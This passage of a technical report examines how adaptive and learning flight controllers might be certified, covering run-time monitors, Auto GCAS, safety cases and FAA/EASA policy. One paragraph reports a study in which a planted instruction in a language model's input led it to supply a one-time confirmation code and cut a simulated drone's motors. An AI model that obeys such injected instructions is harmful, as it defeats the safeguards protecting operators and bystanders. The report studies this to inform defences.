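| 175 m | 50 m | 0 |
| 150 m | 25 m | 5 m/s² |
| 125 m | 0 | 10 m/s² |

If the untrusted controller commands 3 m/s² at 150 metres, the filter raises this to 5. If it commands 6, the filter does not change the command. A Simplex switch would do nothing until 125 metres and then pull up as hard as possible. The filter therefore acts earlier but more gently, and a larger c makes it behave more like the switch.

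Both designs depend on the same model of the aircraft. Hobbs and colleagues warn that the guarantees no longer hold when the real system differs significantly from its model. The damaged aircraft needs 250 metres to recover even without a delay, but the filter does not command any pull-up until 175 metres.

Papers disagree somewhat about how smoothly filters work. Hobbs and colleagues list smooth corrections among the reasons filters are popular. Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, say that filters introduce chattering, rapid back-and-forth switching of the command. Both may be right. The equations above give a smooth correction, but a real filter recalculates it at intervals from noisy measurements, which could turn the correction on and off near the edge.

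While the backup is overriding a learning controller, the learning controller may keep adapting to flight data that its commands did not produce. In the earlier example with one gain, the rule k′ = gx² raises k whenever there is a deviation, whether or not the controller's commands reach the actuators. If the backup flies for two seconds while x stays at 0.5, with g = 1, k rises by 0.5. The learning controller then resumes control with a gain that reflects the backup's performance. Designers can avoid this by stopping the learning during an override. They can also give the untrusted controller some information about what the backup is doing. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes an earlier design, Neural Simplex, that does this in a limited way to reduce unnecessary switches to the backup.

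### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

The best operational evidence for run-time assurance comes from the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which overrides human pilots. The US Air Force began fitting it to F-16 fighters in September 2014. The system continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it pulled up now, and compares that path with a digital terrain map. If the path is about to touch the ground, the system rolls the wings level, pulls up at five times the force of gravity, and then returns control to the pilot.

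Hobbs and colleagues recount a rescue in May 2016. A student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor was shouting over the radio for the student to recover when the system took over and pulled the aircraft out of the dive, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

*Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, a page by the Air Force laboratory (AFRL) that developed the system, credits it with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* counts 13 pilots saved in 12 rescues. Flying a working aircraft into the ground causes 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths, and AFRL says the system can prevent 98 per cent of these. The rescues are strong evidence that the design works on a healthy fighter, but they don't give a failure rate, because a count of rescues leaves out unnecessary pull-ups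 and any crashes the system failed to prevent.

A monitor with too many false alarms can end up providing no protection. According to Air Force Magazine, the F-16 had six earlier warning systems that relied on the pilot to respond, and the accident rate per flight hour did not change. An unconscious pilot could not respond to a warning. The systems also often sounded too early, so pilots ignored them or turned them off.

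The developers asked pilots to dive at the ground from many angles and found that the pilots disliked getting closer than about 1.5 seconds from impact. They set the system to act with 0.25 to 0.8 seconds of reaction time left. That is too late for a pilot to recover unaided but early enough for the computer, and it rarely interferes with deliberate low flying. The 275-metre setting in the altitude example would act with 2.5 seconds left, about three times the upper limit.

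A margin this narrow requires accurate knowledge of the aircraft and its position. AFRL notes that the system relies on GPS and its terrain database. At 50 m/s, a 0.8-second margin is 40 metres, but the damaged aircraft in the example needed an extra 125 metres. The right escape manoeuvre also depends on the aircraft. Researchers studying heavy transports thought a loaded C-130 might do better to turn away from a mountain than to try to climb over it.

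Protection against one danger can cause another. An automatic pull-up could take a fighter into the path of another aircraft, and a manoeuvre to avoid that aircraft could take the fighter into the ground. The Air Force developed a separate system to avoid mid-air collisions, with nine possible escape manoeuvres. Its engineers then had to combine this with the ground-avoidance system and decide which command should take priority.

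### What ASTM F3269 asks for

ASTM International's standard for this approach is F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). It offers run-time assurance as an alternative to design-time assurance for complex functions that developers have not built to the usual aerospace standards. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, who include engineers from the FAA and Boeing, described an earlier draft whose title covered only unmanned aircraft.

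The ASTM standard shifts the burden of proof to the run-time assurance components, which must meet whatever assurance level the safety assessment calls for. If an uncertified pitch controller could cause a catastrophe, the parts that prevent it would presumably need level A. A monitor that compares two numbers can meet that level much more easily than a large neural network can. The developer also has to justify the boundary at which the monitor acts, which was the part that failed in the altitude example.

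The less often the aircraft needs the monitor and backup, the less reliable they have to be. Suppose a learned controller gets the aircraft into danger once in 1,000 hours. To keep catastrophic failures below one in a billion hours, the monitor and backup may fail in at most one in a million of these cases. If the learned controller causes danger only once in 100,000 hours, they may fail in at most one case in 10,000. Engineers could demonstrate that with 95 per cent confidence by running 30,000 realistic tests without a failure, which is far more practical than flying for 3 billion hours. Hobbs and colleagues say that run-time assurance does not replace the need for some confidence in the main controller.

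*Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control* (Ramos Silva and Burke, 2026) tested a simpler guard, a server that checked every command large language models sent to drones. In 110 trials designed to take a drone outside its permitted zone, the models declined 48 times and the server blocked the other 62 attempts. No drone left the zone. At 95 per cent confidence, 62 successes out of 62 are compatible with a failure rate of up to 4.7 per cent, so this is encouraging but far from aviation standards. Testing also uncovered faults in the guard, including a height check that could have hidden a breach of the zone.

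A second safeguard in the same server did not work. It required the model to confirm a dangerous command by sending back a one-time code. When the researchers gave a model input containing a planted instruction to cut the motors, the model returned the code and cut the simulated drone's motors. Unlike the boundary check, this safeguard relied on the judgement of the model it was meant to restrain.

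Ramos Silva and Burke do not claim that their server meets F3269. They did not develop it to an assurance level, and it mostly refuses commands, whereas the standard calls for a recovery function to take control. Refusing commands can be enough for a drone whose autopilot keeps it stable, but an aircraft descending at 50 m/s will keep descending if the monitor only refuses the next command.

### When the monitor has to recognise what it sees

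A monitor can enforce an altitude floor with little more than an altimeter. A monitor for a self-driving car has to determine whether the road is clear, which is much harder. Chow and colleagues want a monitor to be verifiable, meaning small enough to prove correct or test exhaustively; honest, meaning that it intervenes only when necessary; and sound, meaning that it prevents accidents across a wide range of normal conditions.

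They argue that a conventional monitor in a car cannot avoid false alarms, detect hazards reliably and be simple enough to verify all at once. In snow, for example, a lidar sensor, which measures distance with laser pulses, picks up reflections from snowflakes. A simple monitor that brakes whenever a few pulses come back early will brake for snow. If it waits for many early reflections, it may miss a motorcycle. Software that can tell snow from a motorcycle may be too complex to verify.

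Certified control is an alternative in which the untrusted controller has to supply evidence that its action is safe, and the monitor only checks that evidence. To keep driving, the controller selects lidar readings that show open road across the whole lane. The sensor signs its readings cryptographically, so the controller can leave readings out but cannot invent them. The monitor then checks that the selected readings leave no gap wide enough to hide an obstacle. This is easier than deciding which readings are snow. The monitor took 82 lines of code, compared with 2,231 for the controller's part of the job.

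Chow and colleagues tested this on a one-tenth-scale car. When they dropped confetti in front of it to imitate snow, the controller filtered out the confetti and the monitor accepted the remaining readings. They then made the controller wrongly filter out plastic cables, which represented fallen branches. This left gaps in the evidence, and the monitor did not let the car continue.

The method reduces false alarms from snow but does not eliminate false alarms. A second monitor checked the lane lines that a driving program had identified in recorded road video. It caught several mistakes, but it also rejected the evidence when a line was faded or when cars queuing at a traffic light hid the markings. A car that stopped at every rejection would be of little use on such roads. The lidar monitor, at the researchers' setting, could rule out a car in the lane at 96 metres, the stopping distance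 from 70 miles per hour, but not a motorcycle. A stricter setting would need more readings and more time to check them. These were demonstrations, and the paper gives no overall rate of false alarms.

### A list of the network's mistakes

When engineers already know the right answer for every input, they can correct a network without a separate backup controller. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) studied this for two simplified collision avoidance systems: HCAS, which advises pilots to turn, and VCAS, which advises them to climb or descend. Each has a large look-up table of correct advice, which neural networks can compress. The researchers ran the networks on every entry and stored the correct answer wherever a network was wrong. In operation, the system checks these stored answers first and uses the network only if the situation is not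 among them.

| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Entries that the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Memory for the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Memory for the list of mistakes | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |

The combined system gives the same advice as the table at every entry in the table, so it adds no false alarms there, although it reproduces any that the table contains. The VCAS networks are wrong for only about 2 per cent of entries, but that still means storing more than 800,000 corrections, which take up over 99 per cent of the system's memory. Both systems are still much smaller than the original table, which needs at least 4 GiB.

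The guarantee does not cover situations between entries. HCAS has entries for 10 and 15 seconds before closest approach, so the system treats an encounter at 12 seconds as if it were at 10. The original system blends neighbouring entries instead. Christensen and colleagues also warn that a full-scale version would be considerably larger, because HCAS fixes both aircraft at a single speed and VCAS limits their vertical speeds.

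This method suits a frozen network that copies a known table. If the controller kept learning, the list of its mistakes would be out of date as soon as its weights changed. For a damaged aircraft, there is also no table of correct answers to compare the controller's outputs with.

### The damaged aircraft

In 2011, Rushby examined where the Simplex design would help adaptive flight control. It suits the two uses he favoured, efficient trim and fewer gain schedules. The conventional controllers would have to be safe but would not have to perform well, so engineers could develop and certify fewer of them at lower cost. The adaptive controller would provide good performance within the limits that the conventional controllers enforce. If it learned badly, the aircraft would fall back to a cruder controller and might burn more fuel.

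Damage is different because certifying the backup requires an assumption about the aircraft it will fly. Since damage is hard to specify, Rushby concludes that engineers may as well assume an undamaged aircraft. If the aircraft is then damaged, the recoverable region still describes the undamaged aircraft, and the backup may be unable to fly the damaged one.

The monitor could even stop the adaptive controller from saving a damaged aircraft. The aircraft may have to fly in an unusual way, perhaps with its nose well off to one side, and the monitor would treat this as misbehaviour and hand control to the unsuitable backup. Engineers would therefore have to turn the monitor off after damage. Rushby's objection to switching controllers after damage, whether automatically or by hand, would apply to this too.

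Auto GCAS switches automatically and has saved lives, but it gives control to a simple, well-tested manoeuvre on a working aircraft. A damage switch would instead remove the trusted protection and leave the aircraft to the controller with the weakest evidence. False detections would then be very dangerous. Suppose serious damage happens once in 100 million flight hours, and the damage detector gives a false alarm once in a million. There would be 100 false switches for every real one. If each false switch had a 1 per cent chance of destroying a healthy aircraft, false switches would destroy one aircraft every 100 million hours, ten times the limit for catastrophic failures.

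Damage also undermines the earlier reliability calculation, because it can both endanger the aircraft and disable the backup. Suppose the aircraft needs the backup once in 1,000 hours, and damage causes one in 1,000 of those cases. If the backup never works on a damaged aircraft, the system fails at least once in a million hours, however well it handles the other cases.

Later work by Jäger and colleagues removes part of Rushby's objection. Their system has several certified backups and chooses between them during operation. It also calculates the safe region for current conditions as it runs, which lets the untrusted controller do more before the monitor steps in. The system stayed safe when they injected faults, and it protected a controller that had learned by imitation. An aircraft could carry one backup for normal flight and another for a weakened elevator. However, their work was on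 path-following for mobile robots, and each backup must still be analysed at design time, so the method would not cover damage that nobody had analysed.

A monitor could also estimate how much pull-up is available from the way the aircraft responds, and adjust its boundary to match. But nobody commands a hard pull-up in cruise, so the monitor would only have data on how the aircraft responds to gentle commands. The monitor would also be an adaptive system itself, and engineers would have to certify it.

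Rushby concluded that engineers probably have to verify the adaptive controller if they want it to rescue damaged aircraft. He suggested arguing that the conventional part of the controller keeps the aircraft stable if the adaptation stays small, and that the adaptation stays small if the aircraft is stable. This argument avoids circularity as long as both conditions hold at the start and neither can fail before the other. A monitor could enforce the limit on adaptation in normal flight and lift it as a last resort. But severe damage may require large changes to the controller, which the argument does not cover.

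### Guarding a component or making it trustworthy

Rushby and the safety researcher Robin Bloomfield later made a broader case for monitors in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024). They start from the principle that engineers need a nearly complete understanding of how a critical component behaves, which they consider infeasible for machine learning. They would therefore trust the learned component as little as possible and guard it with layers of simpler systems, some of them built and assured conventionally. The interpretations and proofs discussed earlier are instead meant to make the learned component itself trustworthy.

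Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, call this a choice between "safe use of AI" and "safe AI". They argue that attempts at "safe AI" usually provide little credible assurance, and that engineers should treat learned components as untrusted black boxes and check them from outside.

They acknowledge that some guards will need machine learning too, for example to detect obstacles, and recommend making these guards different from the system they check. How much this helps depends on how often the two fail together. If each misses one obstacle in 1,000 and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss about one in a million. But if a tenth of the mistakes have a shared cause, such as fog, both will miss about one in 10,000.

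There is a strong case for guarding a flight controller with a monitor and a simple backup when the aircraft is healthy. Engineers can describe many of the dangerous states by height, speed and attitude, which conventional sensors can measure, and a simple controller can usually recover from them. Proving properties of a large network is much harder, and further learning can invalidate the proofs. Guarding reduces performance somewhat, because the untrusted controller is never allowed to do anything the backup couldn't recover from.

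The approach helps much less after serious damage, because it needs a simpler backup controller that engineers understand and that can still fly the aircraft. Without one, passengers depend on the adaptive controller itself. A developer could install the adaptive controller purely as a last resort and claim no safety credit for it, but would still have to show that it almost never takes over a healthy aircraft by mistake.

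## Can a safety argument or a licence replace a complete specification?

The evidence that a learning controller is safe usually comes in pieces, such as a proof that assumes an undamaged aircraft, a few dozen flight trials, and a monitor that works in normal flight. No single piece is enough, so a safety case combines them. It consists of claims about the system's safety, the evidence, and an argument for how the evidence supports the claims. Independent assessors then judge whether the argument holds.

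Standards like DO-178C, by contrast, specify only the evidence and leave the argument implicit, as Rushby points out, which is why Holloway and Graydon had to reconstruct DO-178C's argument. This causes little trouble while everyone builds similar software. But a developer who achieves full code coverage of a neural network with one input has produced the evidence the standard requires, even though the reason for requiring it no longer applies.

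### Rushby's case for explicit arguments

In 2009 Rushby proposed safety cases as an alternative way to approve adaptive systems. He argued that prescriptive standards work well in conservative fields because each new edition can include the lessons of earlier systems. There are few earlier systems to learn from when a technology is new.

Rushby also argues that hazard analysis should continue into the software. Under DO-178B, engineers analyse hazards down to the software requirements, then check only that the software matches those requirements exactly. An adaptive controller's requirements are deliberately incomplete, because it will learn some of its behaviour in flight, so Rushby would also have engineers analyse what dangers the learning could introduce and what prevents them. He thinks this is compatible with existing practice, since applicants already propose their own means of compliance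 and DO-178B was never compulsory.

Rushby (2008), in *How Do We Certify For The Unexpected?*, also questions how much of the success credited to existing standards is due to the standards themselves. In February 2005, two engines stopped on an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London, and the crew found some tanks critically low on fuel. Both fuel computers had faults. The one judged healthier was given control of the data bus but could not send anything over it, and the backups stayed off because the computers did not report that both had failed. Rushby suspects that certification has depended on safety culture and cautious design as well as on its written rules. A few incidents cannot establish this, but if he is right, DO-178's good record is weaker evidence for its method than it appears.

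### A safety case for a controller that learns within limits

No safety case for an adaptive flight controller existed in 2007, so Alexander and colleagues sketched arguments for one from first principles. A developer could claim that the adaptive controller is at least as safe as a conventional one, or that its risk is as low as reasonably practicable. The second claim requires showing that only adaptation can provide the benefit. Alexander and colleagues also proposed placing limits on the aircraft's motion rather than on each actuator, because actuator limits might block an unusual response that a damaged aircraft needs.

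The one-gain example is small enough to show a whole safety case. Suppose the software keeps the gain k between 2 and 5, the aircraft's constant a lies between 0 and 1.5, and the measured feedback delay is 0.03 seconds. For these ranges of k and a, the earlier proof shows that the loop is stable, however the gain changes, if the delay is below 0.038 seconds. The top claim, that learning never makes an undamaged aircraft unstable, depends on four other claims.

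| Claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The loop is stable however k changes between 2 and 5 | The mathematical proof | A mistake in the proof |
| k never leaves that range | DO-178C reviews, traceability and tests for the code that limits k | A way for other code to change k |
| Feedback is never more than 0.03 seconds late | Timing analysis and measurements on the flight hardware | One longer delay |
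| The aircraft obeys x′ = ax + u, with a between 0 and 1.5 | Wind-tunnel data and flight tests at many speeds and loadings | One flight with a clearly outside the range, or a lag missing from the model |

The argument depends most on the fourth claim. The others concern mathematics and equipment that engineers can examine on the ground, while this one covers every aircraft of the type in all weathers for decades. Its margin for error is also small. With a delay of 0.03 seconds, the proof no longer holds once a exceeds about 1.6. The aircraft might still be stable, since a frozen gain of 2 would tolerate a delay of half a second, but the developer could no longer argue that it must be. Once a exceeds 2, the lowest permitted gain cannot stabilise the aircraft.

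An assessor who is almost certain of the first three claims but only 90 per cent sure of the fourth can be at most 90 per cent sure that the argument applies to the real aircraft. Any greater confidence in the top claim would have to come from other evidence, and the earlier Bayesian calculation showed that no realistic number of flight hours would be enough to support a rate of one in a billion.

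This safety case does not count rescuing a damaged aircraft as a benefit. To count it, the developer would need a claim about how damaged aircraft behave, and would again have to choose which damage to consider. A safety case lets an assessor see that this claim is missing, but it does not solve the problem of choosing the damage.

### Intent, correctness and innocuity

The FAA and NASA are considering a more structured kind of argument as an alternative means of compliance for software that existing standards cannot handle. It requires a product to have three Overarching Properties:

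- **Intent.** The behaviour that the developer has defined is correct and complete compared with the behaviour that people want.
- **Correctness.** The implementation does what the developer has defined, under foreseeable operating conditions.
- **Innocuity.** Anything in the implementation that the defined behaviour does not require has no unacceptable impact.

Under DO-178C, everything in the software must serve a requirement, which is the hardest rule for neural networks to meet. Innocuity relaxes this rule by permitting unexplained parts if they do no unacceptable harm.

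In *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) tested the approach on a hypothetical system that steers an aircraft along the runway centreline after touchdown. The FAA sponsored the study, but it does not represent FAA policy. Cameras on the nose and both wings each feed a separate neural network, which estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and the angle of its nose. The flight management system uses the three sets of estimates to steer. The engineers assumed level A because a steering error could be catastrophic.

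They could not trace requirements to parts of a network, so they listed ways in which the network could endanger the aircraft and wrote requirements to guard against them. For example, a network might misread a picture that noise or tilt has distorted. The matching requirement is that the training data must include all known natural variations that could affect the output. An engineer can inspect a set of pictures for these variations far more easily than they can inspect weights.

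A network may also give a wrong answer for an ordinary picture it has not seen before. Paul and colleagues consider this normal for a neural network but count it as a failure because of what it could cause. They saw no way to prevent it within the network, so they wrote a requirement for the flight management system. If all three estimates disagree for ten cycles in a row, that system must announce that it cannot determine the aircraft's position.

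This requirement leaves important gaps. Three networks with similar training could make the same mistake on a wet runway and agree with each other. If the system ran at ten cycles a second, an aircraft rolling at 60 m/s would travel 60 metres before the announcement. In the version without a pilot, something would still have to steer after the announcement. The example requirements for the network cover only the angle, although the network also estimates distance. Paul and colleagues offer these requirements as illustrations and do not assess their quality, but an assessor of a real system would have to.

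The innocuity argument is that if engineers have identified and dealt with every dangerous behaviour, no remaining part of the network can do unacceptable harm. It therefore needs a complete list of hazards instead of a complete set of requirements, and Paul and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to prove such a list complete. This is an improvement for runway steering, since an aircraft can leave a runway in far fewer ways than a network can process a picture. It helps less with a damaged aircraft, whose hazards are unknown.

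The study provides a framework for safety arguments but not the evidence to complete one. It leaves open how to estimate a network's failure probability and how to test whether a data set represents real operating conditions. Its network came from public research and was trained on about 179,000 simulator pictures of one runway. The network's average squared error was between 2.7 and 3.7 in the three daytime conditions and 15.7 at night.

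### What changes if the network goes on learning

Paul and colleagues cover only networks that developers train on examples with known answers before the system enters service. If the runway networks kept learning after that, all three arguments would need changes.

The desired behaviour would stay the same, but the intent argument would also have to define when the networks may learn, from what data and how far. The argument requires training data that suits the operating conditions and contains no incorrect samples. Engineers can check a data set before release, but they cannot check in advance the images that the networks would learn from in service, such as those from a camera whose mount has bent slightly.

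Updating the network after these checks would affect correctness most. In the study's approach, engineers verify the network on a separate dataset after training and again on the flight hardware. Each later update would create a network that neither check had covered. The developer would have to repeat the checks before using each update, or prove that every network the learning could produce meets the requirements.

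Innocuity would depend on where the protection is. A requirement on the original training data does not cover later learning, but the comparison in the flight management system still works after the networks have learned more, unless they all learn the same mistake. Three networks on one aircraft would learn from the same landings, which makes shared mistakes more likely.

### Arguments that change with operating data

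A safety case written before service can also become outdated when the aircraft or its use changes. Rushby (2008), in *Runtime Certification?*, observes that certification traditionally examines a finished system, while developers increasingly settle the final configuration when they load the software or even while it runs. Since part of an adaptive system's design is settled during operation, he suggests developing part of the assurance case then too.

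One way to do this is to link each assumption to fleet data. In the one-gain example, engineers could estimate *a* from every flight. If the estimates rose from 1.4 to 1.55 as the aircraft aged, they could raise the lowest permitted gain from 2 to 2.5, which would extend the proof to values of *a* up to about 1.98. The estimates would have to come from flights with enough varied control movement.

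Not every adaptation requires a new argument. Diemert and Weber (2022) classify adaptations by their effect on the system's safety and on its safety case. If k moves from 2.4 to 3.2, for example, the argument above still holds, because the proof covers both values. If an update raises the upper limit on k from 5 to 7, the argument fails, because the proof then holds only for delays up to 0.029 seconds and the measured delay is 0.03.

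Such effects are harder to find in a large safety case. *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* describes engineers who lacked a methodical way to work out how a change affects a safety argument, and proposes a tool-supported process based on a structured diagram of the argument's goals. Engineers would have to do this work continuously for a controller that changes every day.

Operating data can disprove an assumption much faster than it can confirm one. A single reliable measurement of a = 1.8 disproves the fourth claim, but 300,000 hours without one show only, at 95 per cent confidence, that such measurements occur less than once in 100,000 hours. The US Department of Defense nevertheless recommends building up evidence in this way. Its *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) calls for repeated testing and continuing validation, and warns that the performance of black-box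 components is unknown in untested scenarios.

### Permissions that widen with experience

A regulator can also start with a narrow approval and widen it. In *Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems*, Bakirtzis, Carr and colleagues (2022) propose approving specific uses in specific contexts, such as delivering packages in a suburb. They compare this with drug approval, where the US Food and Drug Administration permits limited uses under close supervision before allowing broader ones.

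Testing has three stages. Early-phase testing takes place in a laboratory or in simulation, often before the system exists, while design changes are still cheap. In transitional testing, engineers put the system in difficult real-world situations, under tight control, to find its limits. In confirmatory testing, they closely monitor the system in its approved uses. If any stage reveals something unexpected, the developer may have to return to an earlier one.

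Bakirtzis and colleagues illustrate this with a delivery drone that must land on the spot whenever it loses its radio connection, and so might land on a ground robot. They model the streets as a grid and assign one probability to losing the connection and another to regaining it. Assuming the two are equal, they calculate that the drone will deliver its package without hitting the robot at least 93 per cent of the time. If later tests show that the probabilities differ, the developer returns to the model and recalculates.

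The regulator might then permit flights only where the probability of losing the connection is at most 0.15. A suburb might qualify while a city centre does not. To include the city centre, the developer could fit a better radio, put up more signal towers or have the drone land only on roofs. Landing on roofs removes the danger to the robot in the model, but the drone might wait there so long that the developer would then need to analyse its battery.

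This approach suits drones better than airliners. A failure rate of several per cent may be tolerable while a small drone flies over an empty industrial park, but passengers need the one-in-a-billion standard from the first flight, even if the approval covers only fair weather. Fair-weather flying also provides little evidence of how a controller will perform in storms. Experience with damage is even harder to gain, because an airline cannot carry passengers in aircraft with progressively worse wing damage. Uncrewed aircraft could supply some of this experience, as the AirSTAR jet did for reduced stability.

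### Licensing a controller like a driver

*A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems* (Tate, Grier and colleagues, 2016) proposes licensing autonomous systems in a way modelled on driver licensing. A licence would state which missions a system may perform and under what conditions. The evidence would consist of dependability cases, which extend safety cases to matters such as security and mission success. A reconnaissance drone might first be licensed for light winds over flat ground. Later licences could add strong winds or obstacles, but not both together until further evidence supported the combination.

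Examiners also need a standard of good behaviour that is independent of the controller. Tate and colleagues call this a normative oracle, and it can be a program or a human expert. It is often easier to build than the controller, because judging an outcome is easier than choosing an action. For example, it is easier to see that a vehicle has got stuck than to pick a route across rough ground.

Testing would never end for a system that learns. Its licence would limit how much it may learn, and examiners would retest it periodically and could recall it if its decisions began to diverge from the standard. If a retest showed that it had become competent in fewer conditions, its owner might be able to restore the version that first entered service. In a companion volume, Tate and colleagues warn that an adversary could teach a system bad habits when little is at stake and exploit them later.

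The companion volume compares this with Maryland's rules for new drivers. For the first 151 days, they may not carry passengers under 18, except close family, without a qualified supervisor. They also face limits on driving between midnight and 5 a.m. The provisional period lasts 18 months and starts again after an accident or a driving offence.

The analogy has a serious weakness, for pilots as well as drivers. An examiner sees a candidate handle a few situations and infers how the candidate will handle thousands of others. That inference relies on traits that people share. The examiner can expect a pilot who can follow a centreline in the morning to recognise the same line in the afternoon, to notice when something looks wrong, and to want to survive.

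The runway networks show how badly this can fail for a learned system. A network trained only on night pictures had an average squared error of 21.6 at night and 69.6 in the morning, though an examiner who had tested it at night would have expected daylight to make the job easier. Another, trained only on morning pictures, had errors of 2.3 in the morning and 103 at night. Training on all conditions greatly reduced these differences, but the examiner would have had to know beforehand that lighting mattered so much.

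Human licensing also benefits from differences among pilots. If one pilot has a dangerous gap in knowledge, the next may not, while every copy of a frozen network has the same gap. However, examiners can put a network through millions of simulated tests, and the results apply to every copy. This advantage weakens if the copies keep learning, because they begin to differ and each may need its own examination.

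As software takes over work that crews now do, it becomes harder to avoid comparing it with people. Rushby's *Assurance For Increasingly Autonomous (IA) Safety Critical Systems* describes long flights on which one pilot sleeps while the other flies with help from a learned assistant. The assistant must replace some of what a second person contributes, but a test of its flying skill would not show whether it has a human colleague's common sense.

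### Objections to relying on arguments

People who argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. This confirmation bias is a particular danger in a safety case, because the developer usually writes it, wants approval and chooses what to include. Assumptions that seem reasonable can also go unchallenged. In 1997, monitoring software on an American Airlines A300 reset the flight displays because it treated a roll rate above 40 degrees a second as implausible. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, and the pilots lost the displays while trying to recover.

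A partial remedy is to require the developer to list what would defeat each claim, as in the table above, and to pay independent assessors to look for more. Paul and colleagues cite research that adds such defeaters to arguments based on the Overarching Properties. The remedy helps only if the assessors know enough to find the weak assumptions and have the authority to refuse approval. DO-178C also relies on judgement, but gives the developer less freedom to leave out unwelcome evidence.

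A long argument can also seem convincing and still contain a mistake. Rushby reports that the computer scientist John Knight found flaws in several example safety cases, and accepts that prescriptive standards at least set a minimum level of quality. Rushby proposes having software check the reasoning. He tried this on an argument about a pair of computers that perform the same calculation and shut down if their results differ. The informal argument is that if one computer fails, the comparison will reveal it.

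An automated solver kept finding exceptions until Rushby had added three assumptions. These were that two faulty computers never give the same wrong result, that different inputs lead to different results, and that when both computers receive the same input, it is the right one. The third assumption is easy to overlook because it concerns the parts that deliver the sensor data, not the computers. The solver can show that an assumption is needed, but engineers still have to show that it is true. For a learning controller, people must therefore judge the most difficult claim, which is about how the aircraft behaves.

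There is also little evidence that safety cases make systems safer than prescriptive standards do. Their use has spread, and *Perspectives on Applying the Safety Case Approach for the Assurance of Complex* (2018) lists medical devices, cars, defence aviation and civil aviation in the United States. Some rules for automated road vehicles also require a safety case. But wider use does not show that safety cases improve safety, and Rushby's argument relies on reasoning and a few incidents rather than a comparison of accident rates.

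This is a good reason to keep DO-178C for conventional software. It is a weaker objection for a learning controller, which cannot meet that standard's demand for complete requirements. A regulator can still refuse to approve the controller, however. As a compromise, Paul and colleagues suggest applying the Overarching Properties to the neural networks, while the cameras, flight management system and autopilot can still go through the existing standards.

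## What do aviation authorities accept today?

American and European regulators are willing to approve trained neural networks for some uses, as long as the weights do not change after approval. They have no comparable route for a controller that keeps learning in service. The FAA treats such controllers as a research topic, and EASA's proposed rules would forbid them.

### The FAA's roadmap

The FAA set out its approach in July 2024, in the roadmap that separates learned systems from learning ones. The agency expects its existing regulations to be adequate for learned systems. These regulations require a manufacturer to show that equipment works as intended and that its failures are acceptably mitigated, but do not prescribe how engineers design it. However, manufacturers lack an accepted way to show this for a network that they cannot trace to requirements.

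The FAA separates the trained network, which is a mathematical function, from the software that implements it. The implementation is conventional, so DO-178C can cover it. Only the function needs new methods, and the Overarching Properties are one candidate.

The FAA works project by project until it has general guidance. For each system, the FAA and the manufacturer use an issue paper to agree on what evidence is needed. The final criteria become special conditions, which are extra rules for a design that existing rules did not anticipate. The FAA wants to begin with functions whose failure would be minor and move to functions whose failure would be more serious as it gains experience.

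It also accepts more risk for some aircraft than for others. It suggests that level D may be appropriate on a small uncrewed aircraft, even for a system that could cause loss of control. An airliner's pitch controller needs level A for the same kind of failure. Dmitriev and colleagues found that a frozen network can meet every applicable DO-178C objective at level D, so a small drone may be the easiest aircraft on which to certify a learned flight controller.

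After approval, a developer may record data in service, retrain the network and release a new version, but each version has to go through safety assurance again. The FAA acknowledges that this limits how often developers can update. For example, if assurance took three months and updates were assured one at a time, a developer could release at most four a year.

If a system keeps learning in operation, its assurance has to cover the learning itself. The FAA mentions active performance monitoring and recurrent certification as possible approaches, and thinks either might require new regulations. It gives this work a lower priority. In 2024 the FAA thought harmonised methods for highly critical learned systems might be possible in three to five years, but that systems that keep learning would probably stay at the earliest stage of research for more than three years.

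The roadmap scheduled two draft policy documents for late 2024 and papers on specific uses for early 2026. It gave no date for advisory circulars, which tell manufacturers what evidence the FAA generally accepts. The FAA's June 2026 review of verification methods still called for new standards.

### EASA's levels of AI

EASA sorts AI systems into four levels by how much authority they have in relation to people, as it described in a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific regulators (EASA, 2026).

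| Level | What the system does | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no direct user and no link to a decision | Software that sorts sensor data in the background |
| 1 | Helps a person to perceive, analyse or decide | A camera that points out nearby aircraft to the pilot |
| 2 | Decides or acts automatically under human oversight | A system that taxis the aircraft while the pilot watches |
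| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention in real time | An air taxi with nobody at the controls |

EASA adjusts its demands to both a system's AI level and its assurance level. Only the assurance level reflects how dangerous a failure would be, and neither shows whether the system learns in service.

A neural pitch controller that the pilot can switch off is probably Level 2, because it acts by itself under a pilot's oversight. The fit is poor, though, because a pilot can oversee a taxiing system's decisions but not 50 elevator commands a second. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes Andrew Mitchell, head of training at a flying school, as saying that EASA does not expect any Level 2 system to be approved before 2035.

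### Learning assurance and the W-shaped process

DO-178C relies on tracing software back to requirements. For neural networks, EASA substitutes learning assurance, in which developers show that they trained the network on suitable data and that it performs well on data not used in training.

Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, with requirements and design going down the left side and testing coming up the right. EASA adds another V for the data and the training, which makes a W. Suppose a company wants approval for a camera system that detects other aircraft. The process then goes roughly as follows:

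1. Engineers write the requirements, such as the distance at which the system must detect a light aircraft. They also define the operational domain, for example daylight, clear of cloud and below 10,000 feet.
2. They work out what data the domain calls for, including awkward cases such as a low sun or a snowy background. They collect and label the pictures, then divide them into sets for training, tuning and final testing.
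3. They choose a type of network and a training method, and fix the pass marks.
4. They train several networks and use the tuning set to choose between them.
5. They test the chosen network on the final set and check that small changes to a picture do not upset its answer. If it passes, they freeze the weights. This completes the first V.
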